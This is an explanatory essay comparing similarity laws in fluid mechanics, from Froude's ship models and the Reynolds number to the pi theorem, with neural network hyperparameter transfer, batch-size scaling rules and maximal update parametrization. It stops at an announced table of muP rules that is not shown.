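# Similarity laws for neural networks: hyperparameter transfer, scaling laws and small proxy models

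## Dynamic similarity in fluids and the basics of training a neural network

Two systems of different size are dynamically similar if they behave identically after rescaling because all the relevant dimensionless ratios match. A dimensionless ratio, or dimensionless group, combines several quantities so that their units cancel, as when an aircraft's speed is divided by the speed of sound. A similarity law is the rule that the small system's rescaled behaviour equals the large system's when these ratios are held fixed. Naval architects have relied on such laws since the 1870s, and aeronautical engineers adopted them in the early twentieth century, because a towing tank or wind tunnel costs far less than a ship or aircraft with a faulty design.

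Companies that train large neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, have a comparable problem. A full-size training run can occupy thousands of processors for months, so engineers make most of their decisions on small networks and apply the results to large ones. They use rules for adjusting a network's settings as it grows, so that settings tuned on a small network remain the best for a large one. They fit curves to the errors of small networks and extend them to predict the errors of large ones. They also run small trials, known as proxy runs, to choose between designs or sets of training data. Whether any of these practices amounts to a similarity law depends on what such a law requires, which is clearest in fluid mechanics.

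### Three grades of similarity and the Reynolds number

Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly (2011), in *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science*, distinguish three kinds of similarity between an object and its scale model. Geometric similarity means that all corresponding lengths have a constant ratio, including the heights of bumps on the surface. An exact scale copy of a ship's hull guarantees only this kind. Kinematic similarity also requires a constant ratio between flow speeds at corresponding points. Dynamic similarity is the strictest kind and requires a constant ratio between the forces on corresponding pieces of fluid and patches of surface. Dynamically similar flows are therefore always geometrically and kinematically similar.

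For a fluid of constant density and temperature flowing around a fully submerged body, a single number decides whether two geometrically similar cases are dynamically similar. This is the Reynolds number,

Re = UL/ν,

where U is the speed of the flow, L a characteristic length such as that of the hull, and ν the kinematic viscosity, meaning the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. It expresses the ratio of inertial forces, which keep the fluid moving, to viscous forces, which slow it down.

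The Reynolds number, Re, comes from the equations of fluid motion. If we measure lengths in units of L, speeds in units of U, times in units of L/U and pressures in units of ρU², where ρ is the density, then L, U, ρ and the viscosity appear in the equations only through the factor 1/Re in front of the viscous term. In these units, two flows with the same shape, boundary conditions and Reynolds number therefore obey identical equations.

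Bolster and colleagues apply this to an attack submarine 110 m long, travelling at 20 knots, or about 10 m/s. Its Reynolds number in water is about 1.13 billion. A 6 m model with a top towing speed of 10 knots reaches about 30 million, a thirty-sixth of the submarine's number. Even if the model's shape is perfect, the flow around it will differ, especially in its turbulence. To match the submarine's Reynolds number in water, the tank's operators would have to tow the model at some 370 knots, about eighteen times the submarine's speed.

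Changing the fluid is easier. The same model in a very large wind tunnel, with air blowing at half the speed of sound, would reach a Reynolds number of about 70 million. Cooling and compressing the gas raises it much further. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's textbook chapter *Dynamic Similarity* derives that, for a given model and a given ratio of flow speed to the speed of sound, the Reynolds number of a gas is roughly proportional to its pressure divided by its absolute temperature. By that approximation, cooling the gas from 300 to 100 kelvin triples the Reynolds number, and raising the pressure to a little under five atmospheres brings the total increase to fourteenfold. Engineers at NASA's National Transonic Facility in Virginia reached about 1 billion this way. Cold gas can stand in for seawater here because only the Reynolds number has to match for this flow.

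### One curve for every smooth pipe

One can find the right ratios by rescaling the governing equations or by using the π theorem, which requires only the units of the quantities involved but assumes that no relevant quantity has been left out. Under the theorem, any physical relation among n quantities whose measurement requires k independent units can be rewritten as a relation among n − k independent dimensionless groups. The American physicist Edgar Buckingham published the best-known version in 1914, although MIT OpenCourseWare notes earlier ones by A. Vaschy in 1892 and D. Riabouchinsky in 1911. As Sanfins, Ramos and Naiff (2024) point out in *Similarity Learning with neural networks*, the underlying idea is that physical laws cannot depend on anyone's choice of units.

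Friction in a smooth pipe shows how many experiments this saves. Far from the entrance, the drag of the fluid on each unit of wall area depends on the fluid's density, its viscosity, its average speed and the diameter of the pipe. These five quantities involve three units (mass, length and time), so they can be combined into two independent dimensionless groups. One is the Reynolds number, with the pipe's diameter as the length. The other is the friction factor, which is the drag per unit area divided by the density times the square of the speed, up to a constant factor. The friction factor must therefore depend only on the Reynolds number. Testing every combination of ten values of each of the four original variables would take 10,000 experiments, but ten experiments at well-chosen Reynolds numbers can map the same relationship.

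The theorem does not determine the shape of the curve. In slow, orderly flow, the friction factor falls in proportion to 1/Re, which follows from the equations of motion. In turbulent flow between Reynolds numbers of roughly 4,000 and 100,000, it falls approximately as 1/Re^(1/4). Sanfins and colleagues recount that Blasius obtained this rule in 1911, largely from experiments. If the pipe wall is rough, the size of the bumps must be added to the list of variables. Its ratio to the diameter forms another group, and the single curve becomes a family of curves.

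*Physically Similar Systems*, Sterrett's history of the concept, describes an early test. In 1914, T. E. Stanton and J. R. Pannell of Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported friction measurements on air and water, which have very different properties. When they plotted dimensionless resistance against the Reynolds number, rather than force against speed, the data from both fluids fell on the same line.

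A later comparison is more striking because the apparatus differed so much. Mark Zagarola and Alexander Smits at Princeton University built a "superpipe" 34 m long and 12 cm across, weighing about 25 tons, and filled it with air at up to 187 atmospheres. A group at the University of Oregon used a tube 28 cm long and about half a centimetre across, weighing about an ounce, with several gases at room temperature and liquid helium for its highest Reynolds numbers. Together the experiments covered Reynolds numbers from 11 to 37 million. Bolster and colleagues report that where the ranges overlapped, the friction factors agreed to within about 2% with no constant adjusted to make them match, a difference within the error margins of both experiments.

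### Froude's ships and partial similarity

A surface ship is harder to model than a submarine because it makes waves. Friction between hull and water still depends on the Reynolds number, but wave-making depends on the Froude number, U/√(gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A smaller model in the same water can't match both of the ship's numbers. It would have to go slower than the ship by the square root of the ratio of their lengths to match the Froude number, but faster by the full ratio to match the Reynolds number.

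The U.S. Naval Institute (1907) printed figures for the American navy's towing tank in Washington that show the size of the conflict. Battleships of the Georgia class were 435 feet long and made 19 knots. A 20-foot model had the same Froude number at 4.07 knots, but it would have needed a speed of over 400 knots to have the same Reynolds number. At 4.07 knots, the model's waves matched the ship's to scale, but its Reynolds number was about a hundred times too low.

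Before the English engineer William Froude took up the problem, many thought it hopeless. Sterrett recounts that the naval architect John Scott Russell had built and tested many small models and concluded that they could not help determine how large ships behave. Froude built two contrasting hull shapes, Swan and Raven, each in lengths of 3, 6 and 12 feet. According to the Science Museum Group's *One of four original Swan and Raven models*, he found his law by comparing results across the three sizes. This gave him evidence of how resistance changes with size before he made any claim about a full-size ship.

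Froude solved this by splitting the resistance into skin friction and a remainder. The law of comparison, as the U.S. Naval Institute gives it, applies only to the remainder. If the ship is D times as long as the model and moves √D times as fast, its remaining resistance is D³ times the model's. For the Georgia class, one pound of this remainder on the model corresponded to about 10,300 pounds on the ship. To make a prediction, Froude towed the model at the corresponding speed and measured the total force. He then subtracted an estimate of the model's skin friction, multiplied the remainder by D³, and added an estimate of the full-size hull's skin friction.

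The friction estimates came from separate experiments, which Froude described in *Report to the Lords Commissioners of the Admiralty on Experiments*. He towed thin planes edgeways through water, with surfaces ranging from varnish and tinfoil to calico and coarse sand. Resistance per square foot fell as the planes grew longer. For varnish at 600 feet per minute, it was 0.41 pounds on a 2-foot plane, 0.325 at 8 feet, 0.278 at 20 feet and 0.250 at 50 feet. The longest plane was 50 feet, but ships were up to 300 feet long, and Froude admitted that the law behind the decrease had yet to be discovered. He therefore considered two extremes for the friction on each additional foot beyond 50 feet, one in which it kept falling at the same rate and one in which it stopped falling. The total for a 300-foot surface was nearly the same in both cases, and the true value had to lie between them.

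The model's wave resistance was equivalent to the ship's because the ratio that governs it was the same for both. For friction, Froude had to extend a trend sixfold, though he had a sensible argument that the error would be small. He compared the measured resistance of HMS Greyhound with that of a 1/16-scale model, and the trials confirmed that the combined method worked. The British and American navies adopted it. *Resistance tests*, a procedure of the International Towing Tank Conference (ITTC), still separates the two parts. It computes friction from the Reynolds number, adjusts it for the shape of the hull and subtracts it from the total to leave the wave resistance.

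Engineers call this partial similarity. They match the ratio that matters most and either correct for the others or show that they hardly matter. A scale effect is the error that an unmatched ratio leaves in the result. The Washington tank reduced it by using 20-foot models, while smaller foreign tanks used 12-foot ones. It used larger models partly because larger forces were easier to measure and partly because the law of comparison then applied across a smaller difference in size between model and ship.

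Aircraft designers meet the same difficulty. In Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's example, a light aircraft flying at 50 m/s has a Reynolds number of about 5.1 million, based on the wing's front-to-back length. A one-seventh-scale model in air at the same speed has a Reynolds number of 0.72 million. Raising the wind speed to 350 m/s would restore the original number but push the flow past the speed of sound, where air behaves quite differently. Some scale effect nearly always remains, and Bolster and colleagues say complete similarity is impossible in practice unless the two systems are exactly the same. The useful question is therefore how much the unmatched ratios matter.

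### Training a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. The weights and a few similar numbers are the network's parameters. Width, written n, is the number of units in each layer, and depth is the number of layers. In the simplest design, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights.

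Training starts with random weights and searches for good ones. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, trains on text that software has split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. The negative logarithm is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth, and zero for one.

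At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the loss and works out the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest rule for doing so is

w ← w − ηg,

where w is a weight, g its gradient and η the learning rate. With too small a learning rate the run wastes most of its steps. With too large a one the weights overshoot, and the loss can shoot up and never recover. The batch size is the number of examples, or of tokens, over which the program averages the gradient before it takes a step. Larger batches give a less noisy gradient but fewer steps from the same amount of text. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which keeps the weights from growing without limit.

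The learning rate, batch size and weight decay are hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts. People usually choose them by training the network several times with different values and comparing the results, but this is impractical for a network that takes months to train.

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Language models have mostly used Adam or its variant AdamW in place of the simple rule above. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. Leaving out a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weight then moves by

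−η · m/√v.

Multiplying the loss by ten makes both m and √v ten times larger, so the step stays the same. In that sense m/√v is a dimensionless ratio, and the learning rate largely sets the size of a step, regardless of gradient size. AdamW applies weight decay outside this ratio by also removing a fraction ηλ of every weight at each step, where λ is the weight-decay setting. In plain Adam, engineers usually added the decay to the gradient, so dividing by √v weakened it more for some weights than for others.

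The length of a training run is the number of tokens the network processes. Compute is the total amount of arithmetic, roughly six operations per parameter per token for a standard language model. A network with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and one with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens needs a hundred times as many. Width and depth correspond loosely to the length of a ship, and the hyperparameters to conditions that the engineer can set, such as the towing speed.

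### Four tests, and the difference between matching and extrapolating

A loose correspondence is weak evidence of a similarity law. Four questions distinguish a similarity law from a rule that only looks like one, and all four have good answers for flow in a smooth pipe and for Froude's wave resistance.

| Test | Friction in a smooth pipe | Wave resistance of a ship |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables are listed? | Drag per unit of wall area, density, viscosity, speed, diameter | Resistance without friction, water density, speed, length, gravity |
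| Which ratios are held fixed? | Reynolds number | Froude number, with the hull's shape unchanged |
| Which rescaled result should coincide? | Friction factor | Resistance without friction, divided by the cube of the length |
| Where does the rule stop holding? | Rough walls, the stretch near the entrance, large differences in temperature | Skin friction, and any other part of the resistance that depends on viscosity |

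For neural networks, the list of variables is hard to write because some of them, such as the mixture of texts in a training set, cannot be described by a single number, as width and learning rate can. The question about results also needs care because two networks can be similar to different degrees. Networks of different width might share only their best learning rate, or their loss curves might match from start to finish after rescaling, which is much closer to the similarity between the two pipes.

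The tests also show the difference between matching and extrapolation, which everyday talk of "scaling" blurs. In matching, the small test is equivalent to the large case because the governing ratios have the same values in both. In extrapolation, the ratios differ, and the engineer extends a trend from tested values to an untested one. The same graph can be used for either. A friction factor measured at a Reynolds number of 1 million applies to every smooth pipe at that Reynolds number, whatever its diameter and whatever fluid it carries. Reading the curve at 100 million when the measurements stop at 3 million is extrapolation.

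Matching can predict abrupt changes at one size from tests at another. Bolster and colleagues swung a one-inch steel ball in water and compared its drag with that of a sphere a tenth of a millimetre across in liquid helium. The steel ball was 256 times as wide and 37 million times as heavy. Drag on both departed from the formula for smooth flow at a Reynolds number near 700, where photographs showed the steel ball beginning to shed rings of swirling water. Extrapolating from the smooth-flow data alone would not have predicted this change.

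Even a good fit can be inaccurate outside the range of its data, and sometimes within it. The German engineer Ludwig Prandtl fitted the constants of his "universal" friction law to pipe data at Reynolds numbers from 3,100 to 3.2 million. McKeon, Zagarola and Smits (2005), in *A new friction factor relationship for fully developed pipe flow*, checked the law against superpipe data. It was accurate to within 1.4% up to a Reynolds number of about 410,000, but was off by 2% at 1.8 million and 3% at 4 million. These errors are small but exceed the measurement uncertainty, and McKeon and colleagues judged the constants unsuitable for extrapolation to high Reynolds numbers. Friction still depended on the Reynolds number alone, so the similarity law held even though the fitted curve was inaccurate.

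Extrapolating a power law can lead to much larger errors, as experiments on heat transfer show. In a fluid heated from below, the flow of heat rises as a power of the Rayleigh number, a dimensionless measure of the temperature difference. The Oregon group found an exponent of 0.31 throughout its range. A group in Grenoble with a nearly identical apparatus found that the exponent switched to 0.39 near a Rayleigh number of 2 × 10¹¹. The two sets of data hardly differ on the laboratory graph. But planets and stars have Rayleigh numbers of perhaps 10²⁰ to 10³⁰, and by 10²⁴ the two exponents give answers that differ by a factor of about ten. A later experiment with pressurised gas agreed with the Oregon result, but there was still no consensus about the highest Rayleigh numbers when Bolster and colleagues wrote. AI companies also mostly use power laws to predict the loss of a large network from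 small runs, and no theory supplies the constants.

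## Whether a similarity law needs known governing equations

The Reynolds number comes from the equations of fluid motion, and nothing comparable seems to exist for a network in training. A sceptic could argue that neural networks therefore have no similarity laws, because such laws come from governing equations and nobody knows the governing equations of neural networks. On this view, every rule for applying the results of small runs to large ones is a fitted law, however well it has worked so far.

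Both premises are false as stated, but a weaker version of each is true. These weaker versions make similarity harder to establish for networks than for ships.

### What Buckingham's argument requires

Buckingham's papers of 1914 define similarity for physical systems in general. Sterrett sets out the reasoning. Suppose that the quantities describing a system obey some relation, with none left out. By the π theorem, it reduces to

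Ψ(Π₁, Π₂, …) = 0,

where each Π is a dimensionless group and Ψ is some function. Now change the quantities in any way that leaves every Π at its old value. The altered system obeys the same relation, and Buckingham calls the two systems physically similar with respect to it. They may still differ in some other experiment.

Sterrett stresses that the relation only has to exist. Nobody needs to know Ψ, because a measurement on one system holds for every other system with the same Πs. George Stokes and Hermann von Helmholtz had worked from the differential equations of fluids in the nineteenth century, but Buckingham's argument did not use these equations. He wrote to Lord Rayleigh that physics was involved only at the start, in deciding which variables to consider, and that the rest was algebra.

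The bending of starlight by the Sun shows that a similarity law can be found with little theory. Bolster and colleagues list the angle of deflection, the Sun's mass m, the closest distance r between the ray and the Sun's centre, the gravitational constant G and the speed of light c. The units imply that a small deflection is proportional to Gm/(rc²). Newton's physics and general relativity have different governing equations, but both give this scaling. They differ only in the factor in front of the expression, which is 2 in Newton's physics and 4 in general relativity. Measurements confirm the factor of 4 to within 0.02%.

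Someone still had to put G and c on the list. Bridgman's *Dimensional Analysis* (1922) shows what happens when a constant is left out, using the period of two bodies orbiting each other. An experimenter can vary only the two masses and the distance between them, but no combination of these has units of time, so the analysis fails until one adds G. The omission is obvious in this case, but Bridgman worried about cases where it would not be, and an engineer would learn of the missing constant only when a bridge fell down.

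His remedy was to imagine writing out the equations of motion, at least far enough to see which quantities enter them, without actually writing or solving them. For example, a drop of liquid vibrating under its own surface tension has a period proportional to √(dr³/s), where d is its density, r its radius and s its surface tension. Forces between atoms cause the surface tension, but they affect the period only through s, so one can leave them out. One can leave out viscosity and compressibility only under certain conditions, which a physicist knows from experience or from the equations of hydrodynamics.

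Others in the 1920s wanted more than this. *Tatiana Ehrenfest-Afanassjewa's Contributions to Dimensional Analysis* (Jalloh, 2025) recounts that the physicist Norman Campbell thought dimensional reasoning useless before one knew the relevant laws. A dispute over units seemed to support him. Rayleigh had analysed the heat that a warm body loses to a stream of liquid, counting temperature as an independent unit, and found one unknown function of a single dimensionless group. Riabouchinsky objected that temperature is the average energy of molecules. This removes one unit and makes the unknown function depend on two groups, so knowing more physics gives a weaker result. Campbell answered that the units appropriate to temperature depend on which laws matter in the problem, and that the molecular law does not matter in this one.

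A similarity law does not need known equations, but it does need a complete list of the quantities that matter. In physics, that list usually comes from long experience with equations, though Froude's work is a partial exception, since he found his law by comparing hulls of three lengths. Nobody has comparable experience with networks, and Sterrett leaves open whether the concept of similar systems applies to sciences other than physics.

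### What the training equations leave out

The equations that govern a neural network's training are known. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that training directly exposes its "equations of motion". An engineer chooses the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule, and can record every weight and gradient at every step. Few other complex systems are so easy to inspect. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to their complexity. A network can have hundreds of billions of weights that affect one another in nonlinear ways, and the outcome of training depends subtly on the hyperparameters.

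Even with these equations, researchers lack the kind of simple description that Stokes had for a fluid. In the equations for a fluid of constant density, two constants, density and viscosity, represent everything about the fluid. In the update rule w ← w − ηg, the gradient g depends on all the other weights and on the text in the batch, and no such constants represent a training set. Researchers can read every document in the set, but Simon and colleagues write that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". They consider it possible that a network learns mainly from a small set of statistics of its data, but nobody knows which statistics these would be, or whether they are the same for every network and at every stage of training.

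There are also no closed equations for large-scale quantities such as the loss. A set of equations is closed if the present values of its quantities are enough to determine their future values. The flow equations are closed, so one can calculate what a fluid will do next from its velocity and pressure throughout, without following any molecule. Nobody can calculate a language model's loss this way, because two networks with the same loss now may have different losses later in training. The only general way to find out is to update all their weights.

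Theorists have closed equations for simplified networks. If they remove the nonlinear functions from a network and choose suitable starting weights and inputs, training separates into independent equations, one for each pattern in the data, and the network learns the strongest patterns first. Another simplification treats the network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights, which lets theorists predict its error on new data quite accurately from the statistics of the inputs. But realistic networks also learn new internal representations, which this simplification rules out, so the theory tends to overestimate how much data they need. No theory yet reliably predicts even the exponents of the power laws that laboratories fit to the loss of realistic networks.

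### Why units do not help

A complete list of variables would not be enough for networks, because the π theorem reduces the number of variables only when they have units. Smooth-pipe friction involves five quantities and three units, which leaves two dimensionless groups. Width, depth, batch size and the number of steps are counts, which have no units, so ten such quantities would leave ten groups. Bridgman noticed a similar failure in biology. He thought that most biological measurements could fit into equations valid in any units only by adding one constant for every variable, in which case dimensional analysis gives no information.

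*Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi* (Bakarji, Callaham and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that search measurements for the dimensionless groups that best collapse the data onto a single curve. The algorithms consider only combinations of variables whose units cancel, which narrows the search. A neural network's width, batch size and step count have no units, so nearly any combination of their powers would qualify, and some will fit a limited set of runs by luck.

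Giving the loss and the weights artificial units yields a dimensionless quantity, the learning rate times the curvature of the loss. The gradient g has units of loss per weight, so the learning rate η in w ← w − ηg must have units of weight squared per loss. The curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a weight moves, has units of loss per weight squared.

The critical value of this product is 2. Suppose the loss along some direction is quadratic with curvature a. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa, so if ηa is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last. Simon and colleagues reproduce experiments that trained networks of three designs to classify small images, using the whole training set for every step. For each learning rate tried, the largest curvature rose during training until it reached about 2/η, then stayed near or just above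 that value. This dimensionless group therefore behaves regularly across different networks. However, units alone do not give the number 2 or the curvature's tendency to rise towards 2/η, and they have no bearing on width, batch size or the number of steps.

Ehrenfest-Afanassjewa's work suggests another source of constraints. She was a mathematician and physicist who distrusted dimensional analysis and preferred what she called the method of similitude. As Jalloh explains, this method starts from the fundamental equations of a problem and looks for changes to the quantities that leave the equations unchanged. Such a change is a symmetry, and it can be defined without units. Bridgman objected that the method required too much knowledge, because a working physicist often knows only the general character of a system. His objection is weaker for neural networks, because their update rule is known.

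### A symmetry between learning rate and batch size

The best-known approximate symmetry of training is the linear scaling rule for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the simple update rule to random batches. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size and halving the number of steps keeps the weights on nearly the same path.

It follows from adding up a few steps. Let G be the gradient averaged over all the training data, and s the typical difference between G and the gradient of a single example. With B examples in a batch, the error in the batch's gradient is about s/√B. Over T steps, few enough that G hardly changes, the random errors partly cancel and a weight moves by

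−TηG, give or take ηs√(T/B).

Doubling η and B while halving T leaves both terms unchanged. In the first term, the changes to η and T cancel. In the second, T/B falls to a quarter, so its square root halves and offsets the doubled η. A run with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 256 and 10,000 steps should therefore resemble one with a learning rate of 0.2, batches of 512 and 5,000 steps, which processes the same 2.56 million examples.

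Theorists get the same result by treating training as continuous motion with random jolts. Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps taken. For small steps, SGD approximately follows the stochastic differential equation

dw = −G(w) dt + √(η/B) S(w) dZ,

where S(w) describes how gradients vary between examples and dZ is a small random jolt. The learning rate and the batch size now appear only as the ratio η/B, which plays the part that the Reynolds number plays in the flow equations. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) derives this equivalence, up to a rescaling of time. Two runs on the same network and data are similar if η/B and the total of t match. What coincides is the probability of each path, since the runs draw different random batches.

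Adam needs a different rule because it divides by √v, a running estimate of gradient size. If random error dominates the gradient of each batch, √v is about s/√B, and the step −ηm/√v becomes roughly −(η√B/s)m. Adam then acts like SGD with a learning rate of η√B/s. This rate stays proportional to B if η/√B is fixed, so when the batch size doubles, η must grow by a factor of about 1.41. The effective rate then doubles, and half as many steps cover the same distance.

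This argument is only a sketch. In *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022), Malladi, Lyu and colleagues proved that stochastic differential equations approximate Adam and its simpler relative RMSprop. They derived the square-root rule from these equations and confirmed it on image and language tasks. Their full rule also changes Adam's other settings. For instance, when the batch size doubles, Adam's running averages should span half as many steps, and so the same number of examples.

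### Where the batch-size rules fail

The linear rule assumes small steps. According to *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), it holds while the learning rate is far below a critical value, above which the gradient changes too much between steps. The rule raises the learning rate along with the batch size, so it stops holding once batches are large enough.

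*Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) calculates the errors exactly for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship. In its simplest version, for one direction with curvature a, the variance of the weight around its best value is

(ησ²/B) × (1 + κ/B) / (2 − η(1 + 1/B)a),

where σ² measures the noise in the data and κ is a correction factor. If only η/B mattered, everything after the first bracket would be constant. It isn't when B is small, because κ/B is then no longer negligible, or when η is large, because the denominator shrinks. With large batches the denominator approaches zero as ηa approaches 2, which is the stability limit again.

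Very small batches are a further problem in networks with batch normalization, which rescales activations by their averages over the current batch. These averages are noisy when the batch is small, so the gradient error no longer shrinks in the simple way the rule requires.

The upper limit differs between experiments. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) trained image classifiers with a constant ratio of learning rate to batch size and found consistent error curves up to a threshold. In *On the Computational Inefficiency of Large Batch Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), both the linear and the square-root rule did better than an unchanged learning rate for batches of 256 to 2,048 examples, but worse beyond 2,048. At the same point, a straight-line approximation to the loss stopped usefully predicting the effect of a single step, and accuracy dropped sharply. This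 agreement is good evidence that step size explains the limit, though 2,048 is not the limit in every case.

Scaling rules for Adam also depend on what one chooses to preserve. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a range of rules that preserve both the optimizer's memory and its randomness. At one end of the range, the square of the average gradient still contributes to v, while the other end matches the square-root rule. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (October 2026) compared 216 complete sets of scaling rules in one training setting and 648 in another. No rule was best in both, and the rules that came from theory conflicted with one another. Its analysis of a simplified loss suggests that this is because different rules can be best for directions with different ratios of curvature to noise, and a real network has a great many directions.

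These rules also don't determine which batch size to use, because the symmetry links runs that are equally good or equally bad. Larger batches save time because training takes fewer sequential steps, but beyond some point they use more computation for the same result.

### What the Reynolds number comparison supports

Simon and colleagues compare the study of hyperparameters to the use of the Reynolds number in pipe flow. The path of a turbulent fluid is hard to calculate, but an engineer can use the Reynolds number to predict whether the flow will be turbulent and how a wider pipe or a faster flow would affect it. The researchers hope to make similarly rough, reliable predictions about training.

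In one example that fits this description well, they trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three, and multiplied the larger network's output by a constant. With a constant of 0.1, the larger network's weights grew and clustered around the directions that the three-unit network used. With a constant of 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell. Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy. A single dimensionless number separates the two regimes, somewhat as the Reynolds number separates smooth from turbulent flow.

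The comparison supports predictions about regimes and the direction of a change, but not the stronger use of the Reynolds number, which is to apply a measurement from one pipe to another. That would require a full set of ratios for networks and evidence that matching them makes rescaled results coincide. The batch-size symmetry comes closest so far, but it relates runs of a single network, and ship designers needed a law that works across sizes.

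### Infinite width and the counting of powers

Theorists mostly compare networks of different sizes by asking what happens as width goes to infinity. Physicists similarly derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles and apply it to a real flask. Simon and colleagues use the term "Discretization Hypothesis" for the belief behind this approach, that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, just as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Width and depth correspond to the grid's resolution.

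If the hypothesis is right, a small and a large network resemble each other because both are close to the same limit. This similarity is weaker than Froude's. Matching the Froude number makes the waves equivalent however small the model is, but a narrow network always approximates the limit less closely than a wide one. Nobody has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit from finite size would refute it, if that benefit could not be obtained in any other way.

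Taking network size to infinity with a fixed amount of data cannot explain how loss falls as both networks and datasets grow, because an infinitely large network can fit every training example perfectly. Some theorists therefore let both go to infinity while holding the ratio of data to parameters fixed, which is closer to matching dimensionless groups.

For width alone, the theory has produced usable rules. Yang, Hu and colleagues set three conditions in *Tensor Programs V* that must hold throughout training: activations keep the same typical size as width grows, the output stays bounded, and every parameter changes as much as it can without making training diverge. The rules that satisfy these conditions make up the maximal update parametrization (μP). In his slides, Greg Yang describes the derivation of these rules as "dimension analysis in width".

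Yang's method resembles dimensional analysis in how it tracks exponents. A physicist gives each quantity an exponent for length and checks that the exponents balance. Yang uses exponents for the width n instead, and chooses the rules so that activations have an exponent of zero. The learning rate takes the form η = η₀nᶜ, with c fixed by theory. Researchers then keep η₀ = η/nᶜ constant between networks, much as engineers keep the Froude number constant between hulls.

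But a change of units leaves a ship as it was, while a change of width produces a different network. Exponents of length are exact at every size, whereas exponents of width describe a trend as n grows without limit, and the calculation drops all constant factors. The analogy therefore justifies the value of c, but the best η₀ has to be found by experiment. The analogy also does not show how wide a network must be before the trend is accurate, or give any reason to expect equal losses. Balancing the exponents is not enough to determine which rules to use, since some choices give a well-behaved limit in which training is lazy. Yang and colleagues reject that limit because the best hyperparameters do not carry over between widths under it.

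Yang's slides also draw a parallel with effective field theories, which describe nature only up to some maximum energy. When physicists change that maximum, they adjust the theory's constants to keep its predictions the same, and an engineer who widens a network adjusts its hyperparameters in a similar way. The slides leave open whether there is a principled rule for other quantities that grow with a training run, such as its length. Keeping hyperparameters fixed as these quantities grow seemed to work tolerably in experiments, but Yang expected it to stop working at larger scales.

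## How maximal update parametrization rescales a network with its width

The exponents in the maximal update parametrization (μP) follow from how fast a sum grows with its number of terms. Take one unit in a hidden layer of width n. It receives n activations x₁, …, xₙ from the previous layer, each of typical size 1, and computes

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

For h to keep the same typical size at every width, the weights must shrink as n grows. How fast depends on whether the terms in the sum cancel. Before training, the weights are random and as often negative as positive, so most of the sum cancels and its typical size grows only as √n. A sum of 256 such terms of size 1 typically has a magnitude of about 16, and a sum of 4,096 has a magnitude of about 64. Initial weights of typical size 1/√n, or variance 1/n, therefore keep the typical size of h near 1. The standard parametrization already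 uses this rule.

The changes that training makes to the weights are not random. The gradient for wᵢ is δxᵢ, where δ is the change in loss for a small change in h. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, which on the first step leaves only its sign, so wᵢ moves by −η · sign(δxᵢ). When the same input arrives again, h has changed by

Δh = −η · sign(δ) · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

Every term now has the same sign, and the sum grows as n. With a learning rate of 0.001 and activations of size 1, a single step moves h by about 0.26 at width 256 but by about 4.1 at width 4,096, which is much larger than its initial value. To keep Δh the same, the learning rate η must fall as 1/n. In a real run the next input is different, so some terms cancel. But as long as updates and inputs stay correlated, a fixed share of the sum remains, and it still grows in proportion to n. Hidden layers therefore need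 ηn to stay fixed between networks, whereas the standard parametrization holds η fixed.

### The rule for each part of the network

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token in an embedding table, which gives a list of n numbers. A stack of hidden layers processes these lists, and an output layer turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some hidden layers perform attention, which mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's list.

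The embedding table's initial variance and Adam learning rate should stay constant as the width changes. The 1/n rule does not apply to the table because looking up an embedding involves no sum over the width.

The output layer does sum over n activations, so its learning rate must fall as 1/n. Its initial weights also have to be smaller than those of a hidden layer. Yang and colleagues show why with a tiny linear network,

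f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ)x,

where the input weights u have size 1 and the output weights v have the standard variance of 1/n. One step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple of v to u and a multiple of u to v. The new output then contains the sum u₁² + … + uₙ², which is about n. The sum v₁² + … + vₙ² also appears, because training pushes the hidden activations in a direction that the output weights themselves determine. Under μP the output weights start with a variance of 1/n² instead, and with matching learning rates neither sum makes the output grow with width. Hidden layers don't need this correction. A square random matrix with entries of variance 1/n stretches any vector by at most a factor that does not depend on n, even if the vector is correlated with the matrix.

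μP also changes how attention is scaled. For each pair of tokens, the network multiplies the matching entries of a "query" list and a "key" list, both of length d, and adds up the d products. Transformers normally divide this sum by √d, which is right when the lists are unrelated. Training makes queries and keys correlated, so μP divides by d instead. The change matters only if d grows with the width. Many model families keep d fixed and add more attention heads, which are copies of the mechanism that run side by side.

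The table gives the rules for Adam. Its last column shows what μP does when the width rises from 256 to 4,096, a factor of 16.
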